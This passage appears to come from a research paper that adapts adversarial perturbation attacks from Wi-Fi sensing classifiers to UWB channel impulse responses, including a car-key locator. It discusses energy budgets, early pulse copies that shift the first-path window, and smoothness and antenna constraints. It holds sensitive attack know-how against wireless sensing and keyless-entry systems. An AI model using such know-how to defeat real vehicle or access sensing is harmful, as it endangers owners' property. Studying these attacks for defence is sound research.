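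The PSR is −24.4 dB. An attacker who could set every tap separately would need only about −29.7 dB to reach the decision boundary, but would have to write to the receiver's data, whereas the tag only needs to control its own pulses. A scrambled timestamp sequence would not prevent the tag's attack, because the tag is a legitimate participant and knows the sequence. Commercial UWB chips may not allow such fine control of the waveform, in which case the attacker would need special hardware.

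If a UWB attacker reused the Wi-Fi weights unchanged, each late copy of the pulse would come with an equally strong early one, because the weights are real numbers and a filter with real weights is symmetric in delay. With weights within 15% of 1, an early copy can have up to 7.5% of the strength of the main pulse. The early copy doesn't show in Wi-Fi amplitudes, but a UWB receiver might mistake it for the first path and shift the window that it passes to the classifier. The attacker could use complex weights to remove the early copy, or keep it to shift the window deliberately.

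An outsider who attacks a legitimate car key adds a signal to the key's own, so the multiplicative model doesn't describe this attack. The attacker again has to deal with the problems of timing and phase.

The energy budget also applies to a full complex-valued CIR because the Fourier transform preserves energy. It has to be recalculated if the software trims the response, drops the phase or standardises the taps.

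Smoothness across frequency needs a different form. Mixing neighbouring subcarriers with the weights C_ij is equivalent to multiplying the perturbation at delay t by a factor proportional to

exp( −t² / (4τ²) )

With a delay spread of 50 ns, the factor falls to 0.78 of its initial value at 50 ns, 0.37 at 100 ns and 0.02 at 200 ns. A limit for UWB should therefore make the perturbation weaker at long delays. It should not smooth the perturbation from one tap to the next, because UWB can separate most paths and neighbouring taps can differ sharply. Neighbouring taps are related only through the width of the pulse, which is about two taps. The equivalence holds only for complex CSI, whereas Gopalakrishnan and Hailes smoothed amplitudes.

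The limit on changes over time makes sense for a radar or tracking system that classifies a sequence of responses, but it does not apply to a classifier that labels each response separately. Even in a sequence, the interval between measurements matters. Wi-Fi sensing often uses a thousand or more packets per second, while a UWB system might measure ten times per second. At that rate, a person walking at 1 m/s moves 10 cm between measurements, more than two wavelengths at 6.5 GHz, so the phases of the paths can change completely from one response to the next.

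The antenna limit would also need to be redefined for a system such as the car-key locator of Kolli and colleagues. Antennas on a Wi-Fi router are a few centimetres apart and receive related signals, while the locator's six sensors, in and around the car, are much further apart. As with the router's antennas, all six receive the same transmitted waveform, each through its own channel.

Neither Wi-Fi study models how a receiver finds the first path, since their networks take every subcarrier as input and have no window to shift. A UWB version of the smoothing procedure would have to apply the perturbation before first-path detection, rerun that detection as the chip does it, and then cut out the taps for the classifier.
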